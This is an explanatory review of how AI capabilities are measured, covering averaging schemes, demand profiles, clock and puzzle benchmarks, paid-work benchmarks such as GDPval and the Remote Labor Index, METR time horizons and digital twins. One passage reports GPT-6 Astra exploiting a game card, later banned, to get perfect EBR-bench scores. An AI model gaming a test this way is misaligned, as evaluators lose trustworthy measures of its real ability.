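(Fourati puts GPT-5's ordinary average at 58%, a point above the current figure.)

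GPT-5's score falls from 58% to 24% almost entirely because of one zero, for memory storage. A true zero would make the geometric mean zero and leave the harmonic mean undefined, so Fourati replaces it with a tiny positive number. The 16% in the table corresponds to a replacement value of about a millionth of full marks. If GPT-5 had scored 1% for memory storage, its ordinary average would have risen by a tenth of a point, but its coherence score would have risen by about 12 points, to 36%. Raising memory storage from 1% to 30% would add only about 19 more points. The measure is extremely sensitive to small differences near zero, where a test is least able to tell two models apart.

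Fourati supports the measure by noting that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were between 10% and 18% depending on the version. GPT-4's 7% is likewise close to its score of about 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. This is weak evidence, because there is no reason to expect percentages from unrelated tests to agree, and using a different value in place of zero would have removed the match.

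The objection behind the measure is more convincing than the measure, because whether a strength can make up for a weakness depends on the work. Someone who wants a paragraph translated loses nothing if the model forgets it afterwards. But an assistant that handles someone's correspondence for a month needs its memory for nearly every letter, so lacking memory would spoil the whole job. An ordinary average suits a collection of separate tasks, while a job that needs all the abilities together calls for an average that penalizes weaknesses more. Averaging over every exponent from −1 to 1 doesn't correspond to either kind of work.

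### Rating what each question demands

The ADeLe Team instead builds profiles by rating the questions before looking at any model's answers. Zhou and colleagues on the team published the method in *Nature* in 2026. They define 18 demands a question can make, such as attention, comprehension, logical reasoning, social cognition and knowledge of the natural sciences. Each demand has a written scale, which a language model can apply to thousands of questions. A word problem about tax might rate 3 for quantitative reasoning, 2 for comprehension and 0 for spatial reasoning.

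The researchers then give the questions to a model and plot its success rate against the level of each demand. Success usually falls as the level rises, and the level at which the model succeeds half the time indicates its ability on that demand. Repeating this for all 18 demands gives the profile. A model's ECI can shift when other models join the comparison, but its profile doesn't, because the levels come from the written scales. The method also gives a more useful answer to the old argument about whether language models can reason, which is that they can, up to a level that differs from model to model.

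A profile should also help predict how a model will do on new questions. The measure used to check this was the probability of ranking a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. For new questions from familiar tasks, the average over 15 models was 0.82. For tasks new to the predictor, it was 0.80, with individual models ranging from 0.73 for a small Llama model to 0.85 for GPT-4o. Predictions got only slightly worse on unfamiliar tasks, which is encouraging for inferring breadth from a limited set of tests. One demand, the time a task would take a person, predicted success quite well alone, but adding the others improved the predictions substantially.

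The ratings can also be used to check the benchmarks. For 14 of them, the team compared the demands the designers meant to measure with those the questions actually measured. The overlap is the number of demands on both lists divided by the number on either. SciBench, a collection of university science problems, had the highest overlap, with two out of five, or 40%. MMLU-Pro had 17%. Nine of the 14 had no overlap, including sets of questions from the SAT and the LSAT, the American admissions tests for universities and law schools.

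This is a strict standard, since a benchmark scores lower for everything extra it measures. A test with no overlap may still be useful for ranking models, but its name is a poor guide to which ability it measures. Someone who built a profile by putting a "reasoning" benchmark under reasoning and a "data analysis" benchmark under data analysis could easily get the profile's shape wrong.

One weakness of ADeLe is its age. The team released the first version in March 2025, so all 15 models are older than that, and the team has called for new versions to keep up with more powerful models and agents. Some parts of the profile also rest on far less data than others. The curves for social cognition, which an imitation of a person would depend on heavily, come from about 340 questions, compared with about 7,000 for knowledge of the applied sciences.

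### Four abilities instead of one

People are hard to place on the ECI. Most people get nearly everything right on ARC-AGI but do little better than guessing on hard science questions. Many models show the opposite pattern, so no single ranking can fit both.

A version of the index from September 2026 gives every test-taker four abilities. It treats nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, as test-takers alongside the models. If $\theta_{mk}$ is test-taker $m$'s level on ability $k$, the expected score on benchmark $b$ is

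$$\text{score}(m,b) = g_b + \frac{1-g_b}{1+e^{-\left(\sum_{k=1}^{4} a_{bk}\theta_{mk} - d_b\right)}}$$

Here $a_{bk}$ is how much benchmark $b$ draws on ability $k$, $d_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $g_b$ is the expected score from guessing, such as 25% on a test with four options. Fitting the model to the scores produces the four axes, and the researchers then name each axis after the benchmarks that define it.

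| Axis | Typical tests | Best models compared with people, end of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 | Probably above average adults, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Above all nine groups |
| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro | About level with skilled generalists |
| Older question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Below people, but no frontier model took these tests |

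Models lead in science partly because they recall a wide range of facts. On one set of chemistry questions, people with doctorates in the field got 43% right and the best model got 81%, because the questions cover more of chemistry than any one chemist remembers. Humans lead on the older question-answering tests only because data on later models is missing. Most of those benchmarks went out of use by mid-2024, when models were already scoring around 90%.

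Four abilities predict held-out scores much better than one, so the additional abilities capture real differences. Estimates of where people fall on them are far less certain. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores from which to estimate four abilities. Repeated fits produced different axes until the researchers added the assumptions that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that each new model in a family is probably better than the last. The second assumption is awkward for a study of breadth because it makes the fit less likely to show that a new model has lost an ability.

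Even then, four of the ten fits reached a different solution that explains the scores equally well. In it, the best models are below the average adult in fluid intelligence and close to overtaking every human group in agentic work. So the index is good evidence that models lead people by much more in science than in abstract puzzles, but it doesn't reliably show which group of people they have overtaken on the other axes. The researchers also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all four abilities at once, which would have suited Fourati's argument, but that fit never converged.

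### Clocks, puzzles and learning from experience

Single weaknesses are easier to follow than whole profiles. Reading an analogue clock is a good example because nearly every adult can do it.

| Date | Best model on ClockBench | Model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3% | 89.1% |
| After November 2025 | Qwen 3-VL 235B Instruct | 39.4% | 90.7% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.4 High | 50.6% | 90.1% |

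The gap between people and the best model at reading analogue clocks fell from 76 points at the test's launch to under 40 in April. The launch figures come from The Decoder, and *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time* (Agarwal, 2026), which summarises Stanford's annual AI Index, gives those for April. Some of the drop may come from a change in the test, because Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 13.3% to 18.9% between the launch and the later leaderboard. The April result predates GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2, so the gap may have shrunk further since.

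Extra reasoning doesn't seem to help models read clocks. On the ClockBench leaderboard, the ordinary version of the Qwen model scored 39.4% and the version that thinks before answering scored 14.4%. The chat version of GPT-5 scored 32.8%, compared with 11.1% for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort. This suggests that the difficulty is seeing where the hands point, and that when a model misreads the picture, more reasoning takes it further from the answer.

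Models caught up with humans much faster on grid puzzles, which look like another visual weakness. Gemini went from well below the human average on ARC-AGI-1 to above it in one generation. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% in March 2026 to nearly perfect on the adapted setup in September, and ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. Reasoning may have helped so much more here because developers can give a model a grid of coloured cells as symbols, which they can't do with a photograph of a clock.

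In July 2026, researchers concluded that models were weak at learning from experience, but they had to reconsider by October. The evidence comes from EBR-bench, Epoch AI's test based on the board game Earthborne Rangers. Epoch AI's launch report, *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), describes 30 successive playthroughs by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of the models improved, and all stayed far below the 20 out of 21 objectives that an expert achieved.

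The report attributes much of this to how the models handled damage. In this game, damage removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round, and random play loses 3.5. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1, so their days lasted about eight rounds, compared with the expert's 15. The models also experimented very little. Although the starting choices allow 32 broad types of deck, each model used its favourite type in at least half of its practice games. When Epoch AI gave them an experienced player's written advice, they completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives.

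Epoch AI then introduced a direct measure of learning, which subtracts a model's result with no practice from its result after eight practice games. In July, the difference was around zero or negative. By October, according to Epoch AI, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from practice in one setting, and other frontier models had gained between two and three. Epoch AI attributes the improvement to better note-taking, since a model can carry lessons from one game to the next only through notes and automatic summaries.

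The test changed over those months. Adjusting how much text a model could hold before the software summarised it shifted GPT-5.5's score by 13 percentage points, and an outside audit in July concluded that the setup limited models' performance. The learning measure is less sensitive to the setup than the raw scores are, because it compares a model with itself.

GPT-6 Astra's result is harder to classify because it depended on the card that Epoch AI later banned. Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou and Avery Yen found that the model exploited the card to get a perfect score in over half of its attempts. The best human tester had also relied on the card, while earlier models had played it without working out what it could do. A test of learning should arguably reward discovering such a trick.

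A second test, *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026), consists of sequences of related tasks in which a system can use what it learned earlier. Snorkel AI's leaderboard for the test covers 301 tasks and ranks Claude Sonnet 4.6 first, with an average reward of 0.196. Keeping earlier tasks in the prompt worked slightly better for that model than running it inside a full coding agent, and it cost less. All of the leading models are older than GPT-6 Astra, so the leaderboard can't confirm the autumn improvement on EBR-bench.

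### Whether unevenness is shrinking

Models' worst abilities have improved. Clock reading, grid puzzles and learning from practice all moved towards the human level within about a year. But researchers wrote these tests to expose failures, so scores started low and had little room to fall.

The spread between a model's best and worst abilities can grow even while every ability improves. In the ten-ability profile, the standard deviation of the scores rose from 27 points for GPT-4 to 31 for GPT-5, because mathematics and reading rose sharply while memory storage stayed at zero. But divided by the average score, the standard deviation fell from 0.99 to 0.55.

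*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect some unevenness to persist. In Gans's model, an AI is reliable near the things it knows and unreliable in the gaps between them. Gans compares it to a bridge on pylons, with spans that alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long ones, so the average span underfoot is 6.8 metres. Users likewise meet a model's weak spots more often than a count of those spots would suggest. Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, which makes the whole bridge safer, but the walker still spends 80% of the distance on the longer spans.

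Breadth measured against a pass mark can still jump when relative unevenness stays constant. If spans of up to 6 metres are safe, only 20% of the original bridge passes, but all of the improved bridge does. The analogy assumes that new pylons are added evenly along the river, whereas developers focus on improving the abilities customers want.

Among skills that developers train for, the differences are now fairly small. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software on Epoch AI's separate scales, a gap equal to about five months of recent progress. Astra led in mathematics, but Claude Fable 5.1 led in software with 167.

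On the evidence so far, models do much worse than people at fewer ordinary things than they used to, so by that measure their abilities are becoming less uneven. But the gap between a model's best and worst abilities grew from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and nobody has published a comparable profile for a later model. The jaggedness index could in principle settle whether unevenness is shrinking, but its only worked example uses two tasks. Its cap on scores would also hide much of any further growth in the gap, since a model's mathematics can keep improving long after its score reaches the limit.

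## Measuring range and depth in real work

Separate scores for mathematics, memory and vision don't show whether a model can finish a job that needs all three, so several groups have tested models on work that people are paid to do.

Two benchmarks of real work give very different results. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 Pro matched or beat professionals in about 74% of comparisons on GDPval, which covers mostly office work. On the Remote Labor Index, which covers freelance projects, GPT-5.2 reached a professional standard on 2.5% of projects.

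### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) introduced OpenAI's benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. For each task, the model gets a request, often with a reference file, and has to produce something like a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. An expert from the same occupation then compares the result with a professional's version, without knowing which is which. The usual score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties.

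Because the score counts ties as well as wins, a model exactly as good as the professionals would score above 50%. If 20% of comparisons ended in a tie, for example, it would win 40% and score 60%. A score of 74% is therefore a smaller lead than it seems.

In the first GDPval results, the best model won or tied just under half of its comparisons. Models did well on the work of rental clerks and software developers, and very badly on the work of film editors and audio technicians. The public part of GDPval has only 220 tasks, or five per occupation, so one extra success moves an occupation's score by 20 points. The weakness in audio and video is probably real, though, because models also do poorly on these kinds of work in the Remote Labor Index.

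Patwardhan and colleagues found that scores had risen roughly linearly over time, and that models did better with more reasoning, more context and better software around them. OpenAI has since built an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra while writing 22% less, according to IBTimes UK. The 6.2 points are the difference between two models on a new set of tasks, so they can't be added to the 74%.

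GDPval-AA, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, uses the public GDPval tasks with a different judge and a different scale. A language model compares the work of two AI systems, and the wins and losses feed into an Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players. If the two systems have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the chance that A wins a comparison is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

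A model with a 100-point lead in GDPval-AA rating wins about 64% of comparisons with the other model, and one with a 200-point lead wins about 76%. Both models could still be far better or far worse than professionals. The rating is useful for choosing between models, but nobody can convert it into a win-or-tie rate against people.

### The Remote Labor Index

In October 2025, the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index, whose tasks come from finished freelance jobs (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). It has 240 projects from 358 verified freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The projects cover 23 fields and 72 file types. Professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project and an average of 28.9, according to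 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), so a few projects must have been very long.

Human evaluators compare the agent's files with those the freelancer delivered and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version. The share of projects that pass is called the automation rate. At launch the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 later reached 4.17%, and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5.

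Reports from July 2026 put Fable 5 at 16.1%, but that figure covered only 218 projects because the US government restricted access to the model before the test finished. The current figure of 15.8% matches 38 successes out of 240. These results predate GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2, which would probably do better.

The rise from 2.5% is partly due to how the agents were run. In the latest round, each agent worked on a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications and had up to 24 hours per project. A second agent acted as a demanding client, opening the files and sending the work back until it was satisfied or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety found that this loop improved the results. Most models had a budget of $50 per project, while Fable 5, which costs more per token, had $150. Newer models also don't always score higher. Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.25%, behind older systems.

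The early agents' few successes were mainly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and collecting data from the web. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours. They still can't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, although a skilled person can do either quickly.

Three projects that the Center for AI Safety describes in detail show how the better models fail:

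- A client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with its emerald-cut stone swapped for a marquise cut. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude.
- A tree-care company needed a 60-second animated advertisement to fit a recorded voiceover. The newer models' animation was smoother and better synchronised with the sound, but still not good enough to deliver.
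- An architecture client supplied a scanned plan, photographs and measurements, and asked for a floor plan and pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 produced an attractive picture with an image generator. Its actual 3D model was untextured and misshapen.

The bathroom project was also hard to judge automatically. To save money, the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it until its overall pass rate on four earlier models matched the human evaluators' 3.3%. The judge then passed far too many projects from two newer models. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for the human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. To spot the fake picture, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look at the geometry, the kind of work agents are still worst at.

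The AI judge did rank the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90. This is fairly reassuring for rankings like GDPval-AA, but much less so for absolute pass rates graded by a model. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval also agrees with experts about five percentage points less often than experts agree with each other.

### Why the two results are so far apart

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
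|---|---|---|
| Median time for a professional | 2.34 hours | 11.5 hours |
| Supplied material | Request, with a median of one reference file | Client's brief and input files |
| Output | Mostly documents, spreadsheets and slides | 72 file types, including 3D models, audio and video |
| Pass mark | An expert in a blind comparison rates it at least as good as a professional's work | A reasonable client would accept it, judged against the professional's work |
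| GPT-5.2 | about 74% (Pro version) | 2.5% |

The GDPval times and file counts come from *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of how much economic value AI systems produce per unit of energy.

Project length does not seem to be the main reason for the gap, although longer projects offer more chances to go wrong. Within the Remote Labor Index, models' success rate stays flat or even rises slightly as the human completion time increases. If length were the main problem, projects that take a person two or three hours should have pass rates closer to GDPval's. This evidence is limited, because GPT-5.5 had only 15 successes in total and Opus 4.8 had 20, too few to reveal a small effect of length.

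The supplied material probably matters more. A GDPval task with one reference file leaves little to reconcile. The bathroom project came with a scanned plan and 11 other files, and the agent had to extract a consistent set of dimensions from them. *Joules-to-GDP* also introduces 83 tasks, called GDPWorks, with a median of six reference files and four hours of expert work. Running the same models on both sets would show how much the extra material lowers their performance, but the published results so far cover only the original 220 tasks.

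File type seems to be the biggest factor. Language models write text and code directly, and a spreadsheet or slide deck is fairly close to code. A ring or an advertisement has to look right, and the agent can check that only by operating graphical software and examining the result. The GDPval results fit this pattern too, since audio and video were among the models' weakest areas.

The pass mark magnifies every other difference. Someone comparing two memos may prefer the model's because it is clearer, even if it contains a small mistake, whereas a freelance client needs every item in the order to be usable. Failures compound across files as they do across the steps of a task. If each of five files passed 74% of the time independently, all five would pass only $0.74^5 \approx 22\%$ of the time. Files in a real project aren't independent, but requiring all of them to pass still lowers the pass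 rate.

The two percentages are compatible because GPT-5.2 was good at self-contained documents, which make up most of GDPval, and bad at finished media projects, which make up most of the Remote Labor Index. Neither benchmark has the same mix of work as the whole economy. *Agents' Last Exam*, a 2026 benchmark paper, sorts work into 55 industries and finds GDPval tasks in 16 of them and Remote Labor Index projects in 14.

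### Agents' Last Exam and partial credit

*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) attempts to cover all 55 industries, using tasks that more than 300 practitioners contributed from projects they had completed. Software checks the results against a fixed rubric. This avoids the cost of human evaluators and the inconsistency of an AI judge, but it favours work whose quality software can check. The wider coverage addresses a gap identified in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026), which compares agent benchmarks with US employment and finds them overwhelmingly concentrated in computing and mathematics. Several other highly digitised fields get little attention, as does personal care.

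However, comparisons on this benchmark can include very few tasks from each industry. OpenAI's used 122 tasks, or a little over two per industry, which is enough to compare two models overall but not to find out which industries a model can handle.

GPT-6.2 Astra's published 5.5-point lead over Fable 5.2 is on a partial-credit measure. OpenAI also put GPT-6.2 Astra 5.2 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra on the same measure, so the two leads are comparable. Neither is comparable with an automation rate, because partial credit is an average with no pass mark. A model could earn 70% of the points on every task without completing any of them.

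Fable's score also left out nine tasks. To erase Astra's lead, Fable would have to score about 75 points higher on those nine than on the other 113, which is possible only if it averaged 25% or lower on the 113. The omission is therefore unlikely to have changed which model ranked higher. Differences in settings are harder to rule out, because OpenAI ran Astra at its "xhigh" reasoning level and compared it with Fable at maximum.

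A stricter pass mark can make the same two models look much further apart. On Harvey LAB-AA, a set of legal assignments, work scores zero if it contains a material factual error such as an invented citation. OpenAI says Astra passed more than twice as often as Fable 5.2. On a test of financial and spreadsheet analysis, Astra answered 62.5% of questions correctly in all five attempts. If the questions were equally hard and the attempts independent, that would take about 91% accuracy per attempt. An employer who can't check every answer will care more about the 62.5% than the 91%.

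Epoch AI has run the most direct comparison of partial credit with an employer's standard, using its own staff's work. The tasks include graphic design and planning research projects, and the models have to gather the context and use the tools that a staff member would. In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available points on average. The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models tested, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

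This is one small organisation with high standards, and its tasks reflect the work it does. Still, a model that does two-thirds of a task may save its user a lot of time or almost none, depending on how hard it is to find and fix the remaining third.

### Time horizons

All of these benchmarks measure range. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from METR, introduced the standard measure of depth, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It measures difficulty, not how long the model can run. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people.

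METR first pays skilled professionals to do each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs each model six times on every task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how a logistic curve, the same S-shape that the ECI uses, relates the model's success to the human time $t$:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

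Here $h$ is the time horizon and $\beta$ determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A hypothetical model with a horizon of four hours and $\beta = 0.7$ should complete 67% of two-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 33% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is only about one hour. The choice between 50% and 80% matters a lot because many people would want at least 80% reliability before they stopped checking its work.

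A 50% success rate can include tasks that a model always completes and tasks that it never does. GPT-5's 50% horizon was estimated at 2 hours and 17 minutes at the time. On tasks of roughly an hour and a half to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, never succeeded on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Some of what appears as difficulty on the curve therefore comes from the kind of task. METR also doesn't count many short tasks as one long task, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

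The figures for individual models up to February 2026 come from Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (interval 5–66) |
| Best public models, on new tasks | by November 2026 | up to 27 hours |

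The last row comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which estimates that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. METR had to add harder tasks because the old set could no longer measure the best models. The old set had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and METR had warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. For example, Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks available, so there was little to limit the upper end of its interval.

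According to a March note from METR (2026), the choice of tasks affects the numbers more than the statistics do. In January, METR (2026) had more than doubled the number of tasks longer than eight hours. GPT-5's horizon then rose by 55%, while the horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, although none of the models had changed. The estimated doubling time since 2024 also fell, from 109 days to 89. The November figure of 3.6 months is about 110 days, so the estimates don't establish that progress has sped up during 2026.

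Equal multiples of task length may not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes, then rose steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Most of the progress from GPT-4 to o1 was in the range where difficulty barely changed. Later generations have been advancing through the range where it rises, so their progress is more impressive than the usual chart suggests.

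The human times are uncertain too. METR averages only successful attempts and uses estimates for tasks without reliable human times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found that counting failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that affects all models equally changes the level of the curve but not its slope. The slope could still be biased if METR's stronger professionals worked on the harder tasks, because the human times for long tasks would then be too short relative to the rest.

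### From software to other work

METR's main tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. When METR applied the method to other fields in 2025, it found similar exponential growth in time horizons, but the horizons differed widely in length. Those in mathematics were close to those in software, while those for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models misread the screen.

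That particular gap may have narrowed. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. But converting these success rates and running times into a horizon would require human times for the same tasks.

Time horizons may not apply in some fields. The Center for AI Safety tried to calculate them for the Remote Labor Index but gave up, because models' success rates didn't fall as tasks took humans longer, and the curve fitted badly. OpenAI similarly found that on SWE-Lancer, a collection of freelance programming jobs, a job's price didn't predict whether a model could do it. For a mixed set of tasks, a time horizon would average over factors that have little to do with length, such as whether the job involves listening to music.

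Even within software, real work differs from METR's tasks. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* draws on differences that Kwa and colleagues listed themselves. In METR's tasks, software scores all the work automatically, there are no other people or agents to deal with, resources are rarely tight, and a single mistake seldom ruins everything. Witkin goes too far in concluding that the benchmark is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace knowledge workers, since models with longer horizons plainly do complete more programming work. But METR's own results support the narrower complaint that its tasks are unlike real work. Its agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when their work was scored as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

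The November update includes tasks that require more judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays from MIT Technology Review. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on hard-to-score work too, but do less well there than in coding, where they usually match or beat the professionals METR tested.

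### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's agents complete tasks from its researchers without help, grouped by how long the tasks would take a person. The first two rows below are OpenAI's estimates. The other two come from a rough calculation that puts each group at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and draws METR's curve through the two points.

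| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

By this calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, somewhat more slowly than METR's, while the 80% horizon barely changed. If the assumed curve has the right shape, agents got much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. But a curve of this kind always fits two points exactly, so the fit doesn't test that assumption, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data. Researchers may also have given agents harder tasks as they improved, which would hide some of the progress.

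Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses the company's data and reaches a similar figure, 16 minutes at 80% success, after adjusting upward for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. The equivalent at Google is about nine minutes. Naam compares these with 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data and the ECI, which are 33 and 41 times as long, and concludes that the charts badly mislead people about real work.

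A good part of that discrepancy may come from the unit of measurement. METR's professionals start each task with little background, like new freelancers, whereas an OpenAI researcher already knows the code and the people. Naam cites an estimate that an expert in a field may be as much as ten times faster than METR's human times suggest. If the factor were five, the 2.2 hours in the table would count as 11 hours on METR's scale, and the gap to 27 hours would shrink from about twelvefold to about two and a half times. The rest could easily come from messier tasks and stricter standards.

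Human help also makes the figures harder to interpret. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that more than half of the successful tasks in OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour range needed a human to intervene at least once. Success with occasional help is very useful to a researcher, but a time horizon is supposed to describe what the model does alone.

Success rates varied more with the kind of task than with its length. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. Rates therefore differed by as much as 54 points within one company's research work, but were only 11 points lower on four-to-eight-hour tasks than on two-to-four-hour ones. Length could still explain some of the 54-point difference, if monitoring a training run usually takes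 less time than writing the code that serves a model.

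## What an agent that imitates one person must get right

In benchmarks of paid work, any result passes if a client or an expert considers it good enough. An agent that imitates one person must also produce the result that person would have produced. For example, a warm, well-argued reply to a colleague is a failure if the person would have written "fine, Thursday".

### Passing as human, playing a type and imitating one person

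In a Turing test, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of games when its prompt gave it a persona. A machine taking this test doesn't have to resemble a particular person, so it can make up whatever life story suits the conversation.

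A model that plays a type of person, such as a retired nurse in a small town, has to answer as such people tend to. In *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) ask separately whether each simulated person behaves like a human and whether the simulated people differ from one another as much as real people do. Models are weak at producing those differences. In a game where players choose a number, GPT-4 favoured the same popular choices as people (33, 50 and 66) but chose other numbers much less often than people did.

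A model can easily seem accurate about individuals when it has only learned about their group. If 80% of nurses hold some opinion, a model that attributes it to every nurse will be right about 80% of them, but it can't identify the ones who disagree. A digital twin is an agent that has data about one person and is meant to answer or act as that person would. Individuation is how far the twin captures what sets its person apart from other people. A twin can sound human without capturing those differences. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu et al., 2026) found that strangers often preferred simulated replies to a volunteer's real ones, while the volunteer's friends more often picked the real ones.

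### Serving a person and replicating one

Suppose a history teacher named Nora often forgets to pay her water bill. An agent that serves Nora pays it on time, but an agent that replicates her has to forget it too, or at least predict that she would. Wellyanto and colleagues call the first kind of agent personalised and the second personal. Both need to know Nora's preferences, but for different purposes.

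In professional work the two aims are easier to confuse, because the person being imitated is usually competent. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Work Agents*, give the example of two analysts who draw different forecasts from the same records because they weigh uncertainty differently. Both forecasts may be good, but a given analyst would have written only one of them. They therefore recommend scoring the quality of the work separately from its agreement with the person's decisions. They also suggest comparing the twin with an ordinary professional agent that knows the person's preferences. If the twin predicts the person's decisions no better than that agent does, the twin hasn't captured the person's judgement.

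### What the base model supplies and what it can't

*TwinVoice* (Du, Guo et al., 2025) divides imitation in conversation into six capabilities. Three concern content (consistent opinions, memory and reasoning) and three concern style (vocabulary, tone and sentence structure). An agent that takes over part of someone's week must also do the person's tasks and know what the person knows.

An agent's ability to do the person's tasks comes almost entirely from its base model, the general language model it is built on. An agent that imitates an accountant must be able to prepare a tax return, and a weak model won't learn that from the accountant's emails. Data about the accountant mostly shows which skills the agent needs and at what level.

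The agent's knowledge comes from both the model's training and information about the person. A broad model's training already covers a lot of tax law, but somebody has to provide details such as which client always pays late or where the spare key is.

A base model can guess what people of the same age, job and politics tend to think and choose, but only data about the person can show where that guess is wrong for them. That data won't cover every situation, so the agent will often have to infer a new choice from old ones. A better base model might do this better.

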